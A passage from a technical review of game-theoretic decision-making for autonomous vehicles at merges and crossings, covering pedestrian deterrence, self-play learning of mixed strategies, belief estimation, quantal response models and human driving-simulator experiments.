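The crash cost that fitted best was 3 seconds. Soni and Fox think this is surprisingly small, and suggest that people trusted the safety passenger, or that the number mostly measures the discomfort of a near miss. Both explanations are plausible at that speed. The pod and the pedestrians were also playing different games, since the pod's odds were based on a shared crash cost of 100 seconds. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian later admitted to testing the passenger on purpose, much as the people of La Rochelle had tested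 the bus.

### Is it acceptable to program a threat?

In their review, Camara and Fox call a vehicle that must occasionally hit someone to be believed an "undesirable and unethical solution". Engineers are supposed to keep the public safe, and a death that follows from a deliberate programming decision might look to a court more like murder than an accident. This doesn't settle the law on milder versions. In 2018 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked whether automated vehicles should ever be allowed to edge through pedestrians (TransportXtra, *Law review for automated vehicles*, 2018).

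They answer the objection by pointing out that the mathematics doesn't require a collision. Any penalty works if the vehicle applies it often enough. They mention horns and jets of water, but focus on personal space. People dislike having something large come close to them, and a vehicle can do that and still stop. They define a zone in which the pedestrian can no longer get clear alone but the vehicle can still brake, so the pedestrian has to trust the vehicle.

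This mostly answers the objection, since nobody proposes to hit anyone. But a less harmful threat also deters less. By the table above, a penalty worth three seconds has to follow two attempts in five to stop someone who would save two seconds. Pedestrians who learn that the vehicle will always stop in the end have only the discomfort to fear, and that probably fades with practice. The discomfort is also worst for old or nervous people, who would have waited anyway. Intruding on personal space may well be enough to get a delivery robot along a busy pavement, but it seems unlikely to deter people who stop the bus for fun.

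### From pedestrians to two cars

The recursion applies unchanged to two merging cars, and the assumption of equal payoffs suits two similar cars better than a car and a pedestrian. The freezing problem also applies, at least where one car has a human driver who has noticed that robotaxis give way.

The threat doesn't transfer as well to motorway merging. A driverless car has no sense of personal space, so it avoids close approaches only if its designers have included a penalty for them, and a rival company has a strong incentive to keep that penalty small. A human driver does react to a car edging over the line, but at motorway speed there is little room between a convincing intrusion and a collision, and the 3 seconds measured at 0.2 metres per second can't be used to estimate that margin.

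Real cars can also stop, which players in Sequential Chicken can't do. If both players keep choosing SLOW, they eventually collide, and that drives their odds towards one half at the end. Two cars on a ramp that both keep slowing come to a halt, which is safer but leaves it unsettled who goes first while traffic comes up behind. The repeated game with standoffs is closer to that situation. Its crash rates count every double Go as a crash, so cars that brake in time would do much better.

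A merge also differs from a crossing because the two paths join, so the car that goes second has to follow the first and match its speed. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) tested nine pairs of drivers in a symmetric merge seen from above, where each driver had only a gas and a brake pedal. The cars always started at positions and speeds from which they would collide if neither driver reacted. Before anyone relied on odds for a ramp, they would have to be fitted to encounters like these.

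Vehicles may also have fewer ties to break. Soni and Fox point out that with very small squares and exact knowledge of positions, one player would always be slightly nearer and would go first. The pedestrians' game exists because each side is unsure where the other is. Two cars with good sensors are less unsure, so they need to choose at random only when the difference in their distances is smaller than their measurement error.

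## What odds do vehicles learn when they are trained to randomise?

The odds so far have come from solving equations, but engineers can also let software find them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each result and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The program learns a policy, a rule that turns what a car senses into odds for each action. Driving researchers often train policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy act as each other's traffic in a simulator.

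On the standard table, the learned odds depend on whether the ramp car and the lane car share one set of odds and on whose payoff the training rewards.

### One set of odds for both cars

As before, the ramp car goes with probability p and the lane car with probability q. Multiplied out, the ramp car's expected payoff is

1 + 9p + 3q − 13pq

A small increase in p, a car's probability of going, changes its average payoff at the rate 9 − 13q, where q is the other car's probability of going. This rate is the average gain from going instead of yielding. A gradient method, a simple kind of learning, changes p in proportion to it. If both cars use the same odds, q equals p, so the odds change in proportion to 9 − 13p. They rise at 50%, where the rate is +2.5, and fall at 80%, where it is −1.4. They settle at 9/13, the mixed equilibrium, even though nobody programmed the software to look for an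 equilibrium.

Training can instead reward each car with the sum of both payoffs. Raising p also changes the lane car's payoff, at the rate 3 − 13q, so the sum changes at the rate 12 − 26q. If both cars share the same odds (q = p), learning stops where this rate is zero, at p = 6/13, which is the best shared value for two independent cars.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) that this kind of stopping point is always a Nash equilibrium of the team game, in which every player receives the same reward, so neither car can raise the total alone. They also identify broad classes of games in which such a point is unstable if the players change their strategies at the same time but in different directions. The merge behaves this way. If one car goes a little more often and the other a little less, the total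 rises, and it keeps rising until one always goes and the other always yields. The total is then 14 instead of 7.5, but two cars that must use the same odds can't make that change.

### Separate odds for ramp cars and lane cars

If ramp cars and lane cars learn separately, p changes at the rate 9 − 13q and q at the rate 9 − 13p. Write a and b for the distances of p and q above 9/13. Then a changes at −13b and b at −13a, which gives

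- a + b changes at −13(a + b), so it shrinks to zero.
- a − b changes at +13(a − b), so any difference between the cars grows.

Cars that share the same odds never differ, so only the first line applies to them and they settle, but cars that learn separately leave the mixed equilibrium as soon as their odds differ. If each training step moves the odds by a hundredth of the rate, the difference grows by 13% a step, and a gap of one percentage point becomes about 50 points in 32 steps. If the ramp cars started with higher odds of going, they end up always going. The lane cars' rate is then 9 − 13 = −4, so they end up always yielding. Rewarding the cars for their total payoff leads to the same kind of split.

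| Training | Where the odds settle | Each car expects |
|---|---|---|
| Shared odds, own payoff | Both go 69% of the time | 3.08 |
| Shared odds, total payoff | Both go 46% of the time | 3.77 |
| Separate odds, either payoff | One always goes, the other always yields | 10 and 4 |

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove a general version of the result in the last row for a widely studied family of learning rules. Under these rules, learning can settle stably only at a strict equilibrium, where each player has a single best reply, and a mixed equilibrium is never strict. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that in larger games, simple learning rules can't be relied on to reach any Nash equilibrium quickly.

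### What this means for a fleet

Self-play usually trains a single neural network, but that network can learn different odds for each role. If its inputs show which lane is ending, it can learn to go when on the ramp and yield when in the lane, and its training follows the equations for separate learners. Whether a fleet learns to randomise at 9/13 therefore depends more on the inputs than on the number of networks. Randomising should survive only where the two cars cannot tell their roles apart from the inputs, as in an exact head-on tie.

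The equations also favour neither order on the symmetric table, so small random differences in the network's starting settings decide whether the fleet learns ramp-first or lane-first. Two companies that train separately could easily learn opposite conventions. Each convention would work perfectly in its own company's simulator, but the two companies' cars would crash or reach a standoff when they met. A real ramp is less symmetric than the table, which may push both companies towards the same order, but self-play tests can't confirm that because every car in them comes from the same fleet.

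### Learning paths as well as odds

Go and Yield simplify what a planner does. In a trajectory game, each vehicle chooses a whole path, including its speed at every point. There are infinitely many paths, so a program must find a few worth choosing between before it can randomise.

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games*, do this as follows:

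1. A neural network for each player takes both players' positions and speeds and proposes a few rough targets.
2. An optimiser turns each target into a path that the vehicle can follow within its limits.
3. The program scores every pairing of one player's paths with the other's, which fills a payoff table.
4. A solver finds an equilibrium of that table, and this gives the odds.
5. During training, the program works out how each player's expected score depends on its network's settings and adjusts them in that player's favour.

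The networks learn the paths. The odds come from solving a new table each time the players plan.

The test was a game of tag in which a pursuer chases an evader around a pentagon. In one experiment, the evader had 20 paths, sampled in advance to cover much of the space. The pursuer either sampled between one and 20 paths from the same source or learned two. Over 50 random starts, the pursuer did better with more sampled paths, but even 20 did not match the two learned ones. A merging vehicle has two obvious options, going ahead or behind, so a few well-chosen paths should suit a merge too.

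Peters and colleagues then set players that randomise against players that commit to one path. Each side solved its own version of the game without knowing how the other was deciding. The score is roughly the average distance between the players, so a higher score is better for the evader.

| Pursuer | Evader | Score with a single plan | Score with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomises | Randomises | 1.577 | 1.360 |
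| One path | Randomises | 1.672 | 1.463 |
| Randomises | One path | 1.502 | 1.289 |
| One path | One path | 1.370 | 0.903 |

The evader does better by randomising, whether the pursuer randomises or commits to one path. With replanning, an evader facing a pursuer that commits to one path scores 1.463 if it randomises and 0.903 if it also commits to one path. Training from scratch took under three minutes on a laptop, and the trained system plans in about 2 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a car.

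### Hiding intent and breaking ties

Randomising helps the evader because the pursuer can exploit a path it can predict. In a merge, both cars do better when one can predict the other. Suppose the ramp car draws its action at the equilibrium odds, and the lane car sees the result before it chooses. The lane car yields if the draw is Go and goes if the draw is Yield. The ramp car then expects a payoff of 9/13 × 10 + 4/13 × 4 = 8.15 and the lane car expects 5.85, compared with 3.08 each when the draw is secret.

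So the tag results don't show that randomising would help at a ramp, and they don't test the main difficulty there, which is agreeing on an equilibrium. Tag is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, unlike at a ramp, players can safely combine strategies from different equilibria. Peters and colleagues found that scores were nearly the same whether each player solved the game separately or it was solved once for both, and they take this as a sign that multiple solutions don't cause problems for their method. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) similarly notes that the best-known successes of self-play, such as chess and Go, are mostly in zero-sum games, while driving probably isn't one.

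They illustrate the problem with a toy example. A pursuer and an evader each pick a point between −1 and 1, and the evader gains a little by being away from the centre. It is a local equilibrium for both players to be at −1, because neither can gain from a small move, and the same is true at 1. If the players compute different equilibria, they end up at opposite ends, which neither solution predicted.

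The method would probably not randomise at a ramp. Its solver, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, starts from one action and follows a chain of best replies. The usual starting action is the ramp car's Go. On the standard table, the lane car's best reply to Go is Yield, and the ramp car's best reply to Yield is Go, so the algorithm stops at ramp-first. If it starts with the ramp car's Yield, it stops at lane-first. Which car goes first would therefore depend on an arbitrary solver setting, and two cars would agree only if their designers had chosen the same setting.

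### Recovering costs from behaviour

The methods so far start from known payoffs, whereas an inverse game infers the costs that would explain recorded movements. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, assume that the recorded paths are draws from a mixed equilibrium.

The method first trains a neural network on individual paths. Given an agent's recent movement and goal, this network generates many paths the agent might take if it were alone. A second network assigns a cost to any pair of paths. To find the equilibrium, the program gives every generated path a weight, then goes through the agents one at a time, lowering the weights of paths that are costly given the other agents' current weights. It adjusts the cost network until the heavily weighted paths lie close to the recorded ones.

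In the test, five simulated agents started on a circle with a 4-metre radius and had to reach the opposite side, so their direct paths all crossed in the middle. Fifty recorded runs were enough for training, which took under 20 minutes. A robot using the method then replaced one agent. It collided in 1% of tests, or 2% when its measurements were noisy. A planner given every agent's true costs had no collisions, and one given the form of the costs but not their exact weights collided in 2% of tests. A robot that used only the first network collided in 8%, and one that ignored the other agents collided in 17%. The method clearly benefits from modelling interaction, but the differences among the best planners are too small to rank them.

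Here, the "mixed" odds describe the robot's uncertainty about the other four agents, which each used a solver that computes one definite path. The robot follows the average of its own distribution instead of drawing a path from it. This would be dangerous at a ramp if the distribution were evenly split, because the average of merging ahead of a car and merging behind it is a path alongside it.

Updating the agents one at a time can also decide by accident which car goes first. Suppose both cars start at even odds in the standard table, with one payoff point counted as one unit of cost. The first car updated raises its probability of going from 50% to 92%, and the second responds by dropping to 5%. A car whose program lists itself first would therefore expect to go first, and if both programs did this, both cars would. Costs learned from real merges might favour one role strongly enough to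 prevent this, but the circle test, with five interchangeable agents, doesn't show whether they would.

### What self-play drivers do

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published self-play experiment, which trained one policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in Apple's Gigaflow simulator, without human driving data. The same network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in one world, and each was rewarded for its own progress and safety. The network gives odds over 12 combinations of steering and speed changes, so it can randomise.

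The policy learned to merge during training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After a billion training steps, only the cars on the right got past. After 5 billion, cars could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, every car got through in all 100 runs without an incident. In a longer simulation with every car set to put safety first, the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents.

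These results are far better than single independent draws at shared odds could achieve, so the cars must be reacting to one another and using their different positions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report how random the policy is in close conflicts. They mention that using separate networks to choose actions and to estimate future reward gave "low entropy policies", which rarely leave much to chance. But that phrase describes driving as a whole, which is mostly lane following.

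In training, the cars also differ in their reward weights, which the simulator draws at random and hides from the other cars, so some put far more weight on avoiding a crash than others. This private variation in payoffs can replace deliberate randomisation in a mixed equilibrium. In the safety-first simulation, the cars lost most of that variation and still rarely crashed, which suggests that differences in position usually determined which car went first.

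Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, provide the most direct evidence on whether such policies randomise. They trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and built 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept their speed. Both cars used the same reward weights, and none of the encounters ended in a collision. The main-road car yielded in 59% of them and the side-road car in 41%.

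Those percentages are shares of the 63 situations, and a rerun suggests that they aren't odds that a car draws from. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines and repeated all 63 conflicts, the order changed in only one. About 30 would have changed if the cars had drawn afresh each time at 59 to 41. If the test used only each car's most probable action, it would have hidden any remaining randomness, but each situation would still have a preferred order. The policy settled on conventions that depend on something other than the stop line.

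In its training data, cars with a collision penalty below a tenth of the maximum were in 49% of collisions, although only about a fifth of pairs included such a car. In the mixed equilibrium of the standard table, by contrast, a car with a larger crash penalty goes more often. That result requires each car to know the other's penalty, which these cars can't observe.

Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, design their merging policy to reach a pure equilibrium. They choose rewards that make the merge a potential game, in which a single function of all the cars' actions changes by exactly as much as a car's own payoff whenever that car alone changes its behaviour. Learning can then increase that function, and a pure equilibrium occurs at its maximum.

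The standard table is also a potential game, whose potential function can be 0 when both cars yield, 9 when exactly one goes and 5 when both go. The two orders tie at 9, so the method guarantees that one car will go first but doesn't determine which. If both cars had to go with the same probability p, the function's average would be 18p − 13p², which is highest at p = 9/13, so training would lead back to randomising. Yan and Liu avoid this by giving their network two extra inputs, a flag for whether the car is on the ramp and a number identifying the car. Their network is also deterministic, so it couldn't randomise.

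In 500 test merges, each with one ramp car and eight cars in the lane, the trained policy had no collisions with copies of itself or with cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. The results are averages over five training runs.

*A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schester and Ortiz, 2025) uses separate networks for ramp cars and traffic cars. Late in training on the fullest scene, the networks kept choosing accelerations at the limit of their range, and the best controller came from an earlier stage. Schester and Ortiz interpret this as a training failure, since good merging needs both braking and accelerating. That is more plausible than separate learners drifting into fixed roles, which could look similar, because a controller that always does the same thing is no longer responding to the road.

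### Meeting a car that isn't a copy

A convention learned in self-play works only if the other car follows it. Against cars that held a constant speed, Yan and Liu's policy collided in an average of 15.4 of 500 merges, about 3%, and its average speed fell to 1.8 metres per second, from 11 among copies of itself. A policy trained alone in Intelligent Driver Model traffic collided almost exactly as often, so self-play did not reduce collisions here.

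Sisask and colleagues saw standoffs when they put their policy among the scripted cars of CARLA, another driving simulator. The car it controlled would pull out to pass a vehicle and meet an oncoming car. Both braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. The researchers conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which is a natural result of training it only among vehicles that cooperate.

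Learned behaviour can also be a poor match for people. In the Tartu conflicts, the main-road car gave way more often than not, whereas a human driver there would expect the opposite. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such habits "alien driving conventions". They add 30 minutes of recorded human driving to self-play to pull the policies towards human behaviour, alongside a simple reward for reaching the goal safely. The resulting policies coordinate with human trajectories that they didn't see in training. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for staying close to a separate model of human driving.

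*TerraZero* (2026) objects that rewarding imitation ties a policy to the recorded driving and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. This is a drawback in situations that people handle badly or rarely meet. But the tie to human driving helps in deciding who merges first, because companies that train on the same drivers' habits are more likely to end up with the same convention than companies that leave it to their networks' random starting settings.

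## How does a vehicle estimate whether the other will yield?

A convention learned in self-play fails when the other car doesn't share it, so a ramp car that meets an unfamiliar car has to estimate what that car will do. Game theorists call this estimate a belief. A belief is a probability about the other driver's action, whereas a mixed strategy gives the probabilities a car uses to pick its own action at random. Given its belief, the car usually takes the best action without randomising.

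Choosing an action at random, as in a mixed strategy, is easy to confuse with holding a probabilistic belief about what the other driver will do. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) advises a merging car without radio contact to adopt "defensive mixed strategies" and, in the same sentence, to model how human drivers will probably react. Such a model gives the car a belief, which it can act on without randomizing its own action.

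### How sure does the ramp car have to be?

Let b be the probability, in the ramp car's software, that the lane car will go. The ramp car's expected payoffs are the ones that gave the mixed equilibrium, with b in place of q, so on the standard table going is better when

10 − 10b > 1 + 3b, which means b < 9/13, or about 69%

A ramp car that put the chance of the lane car accelerating at 60% would still merge, because its expected payoff is 4 from merging and 2.8 from waiting. With a crash payoff of −100, it would merge only if that chance were below 9/113, or about 8%, so it must be about 92% sure that the lane car will yield. With a crash payoff of −1,000, it must be more than 99% sure.

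These thresholds equal the odds in the mixed equilibrium. A car whose estimate falls anywhere else has one best action.

Underestimating the chance that the other car will go can do more harm than overestimating it. In the −100 table, suppose the lane car goes 20% of the time but the software estimates 5%. The ramp car merges, for an expected payoff of −12, when yielding would have given 1.6. If the software instead estimates 20% when the true figure is 5%, the ramp car yields, for an expected payoff of 1.15, when merging would have given 4.5. The first error lowers the expected payoff by 13.6 points and the second by 3.35, which is a reason to build estimators that err towards overestimating the chance that the other car will go.

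### Two cars with the same belief

The threshold rule is deterministic, so like any other deterministic program, it fails when two copies meet. If both cars estimate a 50% chance that the other will go, both go and crash under the standard table, and both yield under the table with the −100 penalty. Each car estimates even odds, although the other is certain to make the same choice it does.

Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each car's software starts as if it had seen the other car go once and yield once, and then adds every choice it observes. After n standoffs, in which both cars yield, each estimates the probability that the other will go as 1/(n + 2). With the −100 penalty, both keep yielding until this estimate falls below 9/113. After eleven standoffs it is 1/13, so both cars go at the twelfth attempt. Each car has assumed that the other has a fixed tendency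 to yield, when the other has been updating its estimate in the same way.

Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, came close to testing this. They put two copies of one language model in charge of two cars heading for a merge point with no right of way, and gave each copy a mirrored description of the scene. Once a second, each copy decided whether to merge first or yield and returned a plan of accelerations. Each model drove 110 trials. OpenAI's o3 had no collisions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collided in 25.5% of trials, against 2.8% for pairs of humans on the same task. (Both models date from 2025 and have since been superseded.)

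Symmetry can explain only some of Gemini's collisions, because the copies chose their words at random and could therefore act differently, and in ten of the eleven starting arrangements one car had an advantage in position or speed. Information about the other car seems to have mattered, since collisions rose to 38% when the researchers left out the record of recent motion, and also when they left out the step of choosing between merging first and yielding. They ran only 55 trials of each variant, though. o3 stayed safe by overreacting. Both of its cars changed speed noticeably in 94.5% of trials, compared with 53% for humans, and they left gaps averaging 9.3 metres, compared with 3.9 for humans.

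### Drivers who make mistakes

Real drivers don't switch from Go to Yield at an exact threshold. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, makes the change gradual. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each player's belief about the other's probabilities is correct. *EvoQRE* (2026), a method for simulating traffic, uses the common logit version, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). The player ignores payoffs when λ, called the precision, is zero, and mistakes become rare as λ grows.

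In the merge, going beats yielding by 9 − 13p points when the other car goes with probability p. If both cars use the same odds, those odds must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(9 − 13p)))

The equation has no neat solution, but a computer solves it easily.

| Precision | Odds of Go, crash payoff 0 | Odds of Go, crash payoff −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 57.5% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 64.6% | 9.9% |
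| 5 | 68.1% | 8.4% |
| Without limit | 69.2% | 8.0% |

The first row is uniform play and the last is the mixed equilibrium, so quantal response moves continuously from one classical rule to the other as precision increases. With the standard payoffs, mistakes help both cars: at precision 1 they go slightly less often than in the mixed equilibrium, and each car's expected payoff is 3.33 instead of 3.08. With a serious crash penalty, mistakes make the cars go more often than in the mixed equilibrium, and at precision 0.2 they crash in 2.4% of encounters instead of 0.6%.

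*EvoQRE* describes the limit of high precision as an even split over the best actions. That can't be right for the merge, because an even split is not an equilibrium there. The gain from going shrinks as fast as the precision grows, which keeps the odds near 9/13.

Quantal response doesn't determine who goes first either. Once the precision passes about 0.32 on the standard table, two lopsided equilibria appear beside the symmetric one. In the lopsided equilibria at precision 1, one car goes 99.98% of the time and the other 1.8%, and either car can have the higher rate. Below 0.32, the drivers make so many mistakes that only the symmetric equilibrium exists.

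Researchers who fit such models to human drivers have had to decide what precision depends on. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) learns a separate value for each distance to the point of conflict, arguing that drivers choose differently as the risk gets closer. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) applied a quantal-response game to merging data and found that the model predicted a lane change in most cases. The paper then adjusted the payoffs, added a penalty for moving into the passing lane, and did not fit the precision. These changes were reasonable, but a model whose payoffs are adjusted until its output looks right is weak evidence that drivers play the game.

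Older work faced the same difficulty. Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, point out that researchers can observe what drivers do but not what they consider beforehand. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, tested a merging game against recorded manoeuvres at a freeway on-ramp. A version that took earlier decisions into account reproduced the manoeuvres better than a one-shot game did.

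### Lane changes around Waymo's cars

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) is the largest attempt to estimate payoffs from real encounters with automated cars. It uses 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's open data, which record the movements of Waymo cars and everything around them. The players were the car changing lanes and the car behind it in the new lane.

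The k-means clustering algorithm sorted the cars in each role into two groups by how they moved, and the groups were then named "cooperative" and "defective". Cooperative lane changers took 4.6 seconds, compared with 3.6 for defective ones, crossed the line at a shallower angle and gained no speed. Cooperative cars behind slowed by 5 metres per second on average, while defective ones sped up by 1.5. The "cooperative" label is doubtful for the cars behind, because a car may also slow down that much for a queue or a red light.

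| Role | Waymo cars labelled cooperative | Human drivers labelled cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| Behind, in the new lane | 33.1% | 26.1% |

Waymo's cars look more considerate than human drivers in both roles. But in the published counts, the human driver behind cooperated in 32.5% of encounters when a Waymo moved in front and in 25.5% when another human did. The 32.5% is almost the same as Waymo's own rate. Either people are gentler with robotaxis, or scenes involving a Waymo differ from the rest. If the scenes differ, they account for some of the apparent difference between Waymo and human drivers.

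To estimate payoffs, Chung and colleagues assumed that both drivers play a quantal response equilibrium. They set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and let the other payoffs depend on eleven measurements from before the lane change, such as gaps and relative speeds. The fit produced 216 coefficients and six precisions. The lowest precision was 1.23, for a human changing lanes in front of a human, and the highest was 2.35, for a human behind a Waymo that was changing lanes. When the other driver was human, Waymo's cars had higher precisions than human drivers, both when changing lanes (1.82 against 1.23) and when they were the car behind (2.18 against 1.87). The researchers interpret this as more deterministic behaviour.

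The six precisions don't measure how rational anybody is, because the model multiplies precision by payoff. Doubling one precision and halving the payoffs that go with it leaves every predicted choice the same, so only the penalty on large coefficients and the details of the fitting procedure separate precision from payoff. This rescaling doesn't change the signs or order of the payoffs.

The model's predictions were very good on average but mediocre for single encounters. Over ten test sets of 2,291 lane changes, it predicted 1,342 cooperative lane changers per set, and the actual number was 1,347. When it predicted a particular joint outcome for one encounter, the prediction was correct about 53% of the time, averaged over the four outcomes.

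The researchers classified each encounter by its payoffs. About 4% were social dilemmas for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind. Most of these were Prisoner's Dilemmas and stag hunts, and Chicken hardly ever appeared. Contests over who goes first could still be common, because the researchers count an encounter as a social dilemma only if a cooperator does better when the other cooperates too than when the other defects. In the merge, a car that yields does better if the other goes, so the standard payoff table would fall among the roughly 90% of cases they count as no dilemma. Their data also contain only completed lane changes, so no row records the car changing lanes choosing Yield. They list failed attempts as a subject for future work.

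### Estimating a driver's style on the move

An average over thousands of drivers is little help in predicting what the driver beside a ramp car will do, so several planners revise their estimate during the merge. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier planners of this kind estimated a driver's aggressiveness, how many steps ahead the driver reasons, or which car is leading and which is following.

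Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, reduce style to one number between 0 and 1, the weight a driver puts on saving time rather than on comfort. The planner works like this:

1. It assumes that the weight lies between 0 and 1 and starts with the midpoint, 0.5.
2. It builds a two-by-two table for the ramp car and the nearest car in the lane, with a penalty if both go or both hold back.
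3. It looks for a stable pair of actions, one that a population of imperfect drivers would settle into by copying whatever pays.
4. It acts on that pair, for instance by accelerating, and checks whether the lane car changes speed as predicted.
5. If the lane car was supposed to accelerate and didn't, the planner lowers the upper limit. If the lane car was supposed to yield and accelerated, the planner raises the lower limit. The new midpoint goes into the next table.

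In a simulated example, the ramp car accelerated at about 2 seconds, and the lane car behind the gap sped up half a second later to keep it out. The ramp car's planner revised its estimate, and the car merged further back, in front of a more patient driver. When the lane car behind the gap was patient instead, the ramp car merged ahead of it. When all five cars in the lane were aggressive, the ramp car slowed and waited.

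Liu and colleagues ran 100 tests of the first situation against three other game-based planners. One was a Stackelberg planner, in which one car leads and the other responds.

| Planner | Collisions | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Final speed of the last lane car (m/s) | Mean time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% | 0.31 | 8.75 | 4.51 |
| Stackelberg | 1% | 0.31 | 8.41 | 5.85 |
| Potential game | 6% | 0.42 | 7.88 | 5.45 |
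| Evolutionary, with style estimate | 0% | 0.25 | 9.12 | 6.22 |

The evolutionary planner slowed traffic least and had the lowest jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as roughness. It didn't beat the Nash planner on collisions, and no collisions in 100 tests is still compatible with a collision rate of about 3%. The simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model and differed only in how large a gap they kept, so their styles were much easier to estimate than if they had differed in several ways.

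With the standard payoff table, both orders of passage are stable in the sense of step 3, so the method relies on differences between the cars to pick one. Two ramp-merging vehicles of this design could also test each other at the same moment. Each would accelerate, detect the other accelerating, classify it as aggressive and back off.

Other recent planners keep a full probability distribution instead of a midpoint. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives each human driver a probability of being aggressive, neutral or cooperative. The car nudges towards the lane, watches how the driver's speed changes, and updates the three probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever type makes the observed reaction most likely. In the illustrated merge, the human slows, the belief moves through neutral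 to cooperative, and the car merges. The nudge both reveals the driver's intention and pushes the driver towards yielding, so the fact that the driver yielded doesn't show how cooperative they were to begin with.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports 20 simulated ramp merges per method. Its planner, which infers whether the approaching car will yield, had no collisions and merged in 8.3 seconds on average. One comparison planner was slower, at 11.5 seconds, and still collided twice. Another took 7.8 seconds and collided five times. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the difference between five collisions and none is probably real.

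Recorded traffic may not show how strongly a driver avoids a predicted conflict, which is what these planners most need to know. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted a game with ten parameters per driver to 819 human-driven vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The game reproduced the recorded paths to within a metre on average. In cross-validation, given only each vehicle's route, it was 0.33 metres more accurate than a version in which drivers planned independently. That improvement is statistically significant, but small next to a typical error of about 7 metres. The recordings could not determine how much weight each driver puts on avoiding a predicted conflict, probably because most recorded encounters are too easy to show who would yield in a hard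 one. That weight governed whether simulated cars collided. With the fitted values, 43% of tight conflicts ended in a crash, and the researchers removed the crashes by setting the weight from safety targets and stiffening the penalty for contact.

### Do people play anything like a mixed equilibrium?

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink's driving-simulator experiment, *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put the two drivers in exactly symmetric situations in some trials. They told each pair to hold their starting speed but avoid a collision, and said that nobody had right of way. A collision froze the simulation for 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial. Each of the nine pairs drove 110 merges, ten in each of eleven starting arrangements.

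In the symmetric arrangement, the drivers collided in 5 of 90 trials. In the rest, one car went through ahead of the other, and each car went first about equally often. If both drivers had chosen once, independently and with the same odds, they would on average have both gone or both yielded in at least 45 trials. So people don't play the one-shot mixed equilibrium. But they had several seconds to react, and repeated random choices could also produce few collisions.

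The drivers' first moves count against that explanation too. Drivers who chose at random with equal odds would make the same first move at least half the time. Across all arrangements, in most trials that ended safely, one driver accelerated and the other braked as soon as they gained control. The researchers conclude that drivers had formed compatible ideas of who would go first while they watched the two cars approach. In most arrangements, drivers got this idea from the cars' positions. When both cars had the same speed, a driver 4 metres ahead went first about 99% of the time, according to the fitted model. In five of the ten unequal arrangements, every pair merged in the same order in every safe trial.

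In the symmetric arrangement, drivers can't use their positions to agree on who goes first. Some pairs may have developed habits, since each driver met the same partner 110 times. The fitted chance of the left driver going first in a tie was 24% in one pair and 54% in another. The screens randomly flipped the view, so the drivers can't have relied on a rule such as "the car on the right goes first".

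These results also suggest caution in estimating a driver's style, because if starting positions settle most merges, a driver who goes first may simply have been ahead. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* makes this point about an earlier study of congested highways that labelled drivers "rude" or "courteous" by whether they let a merging car in. A planner that attributes the outcome to the driver's character will often mispredict what the same driver does at the next ramp.

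In real traffic, too, the two drivers don't always have to guess at the same moment. Li and colleagues measured when each car first departed from its expected speed. Among 225 merges in one dataset, both drivers changed their behaviour within 0.4 seconds of each other in 59%, and one clearly acted first in 37%. Among 63 highway merges in another, the figures were 44% and 48%. When one driver acted first, the other could have watched what that driver did instead of estimating it, although Li and colleagues caution that acting second doesn't prove a driver was responding.

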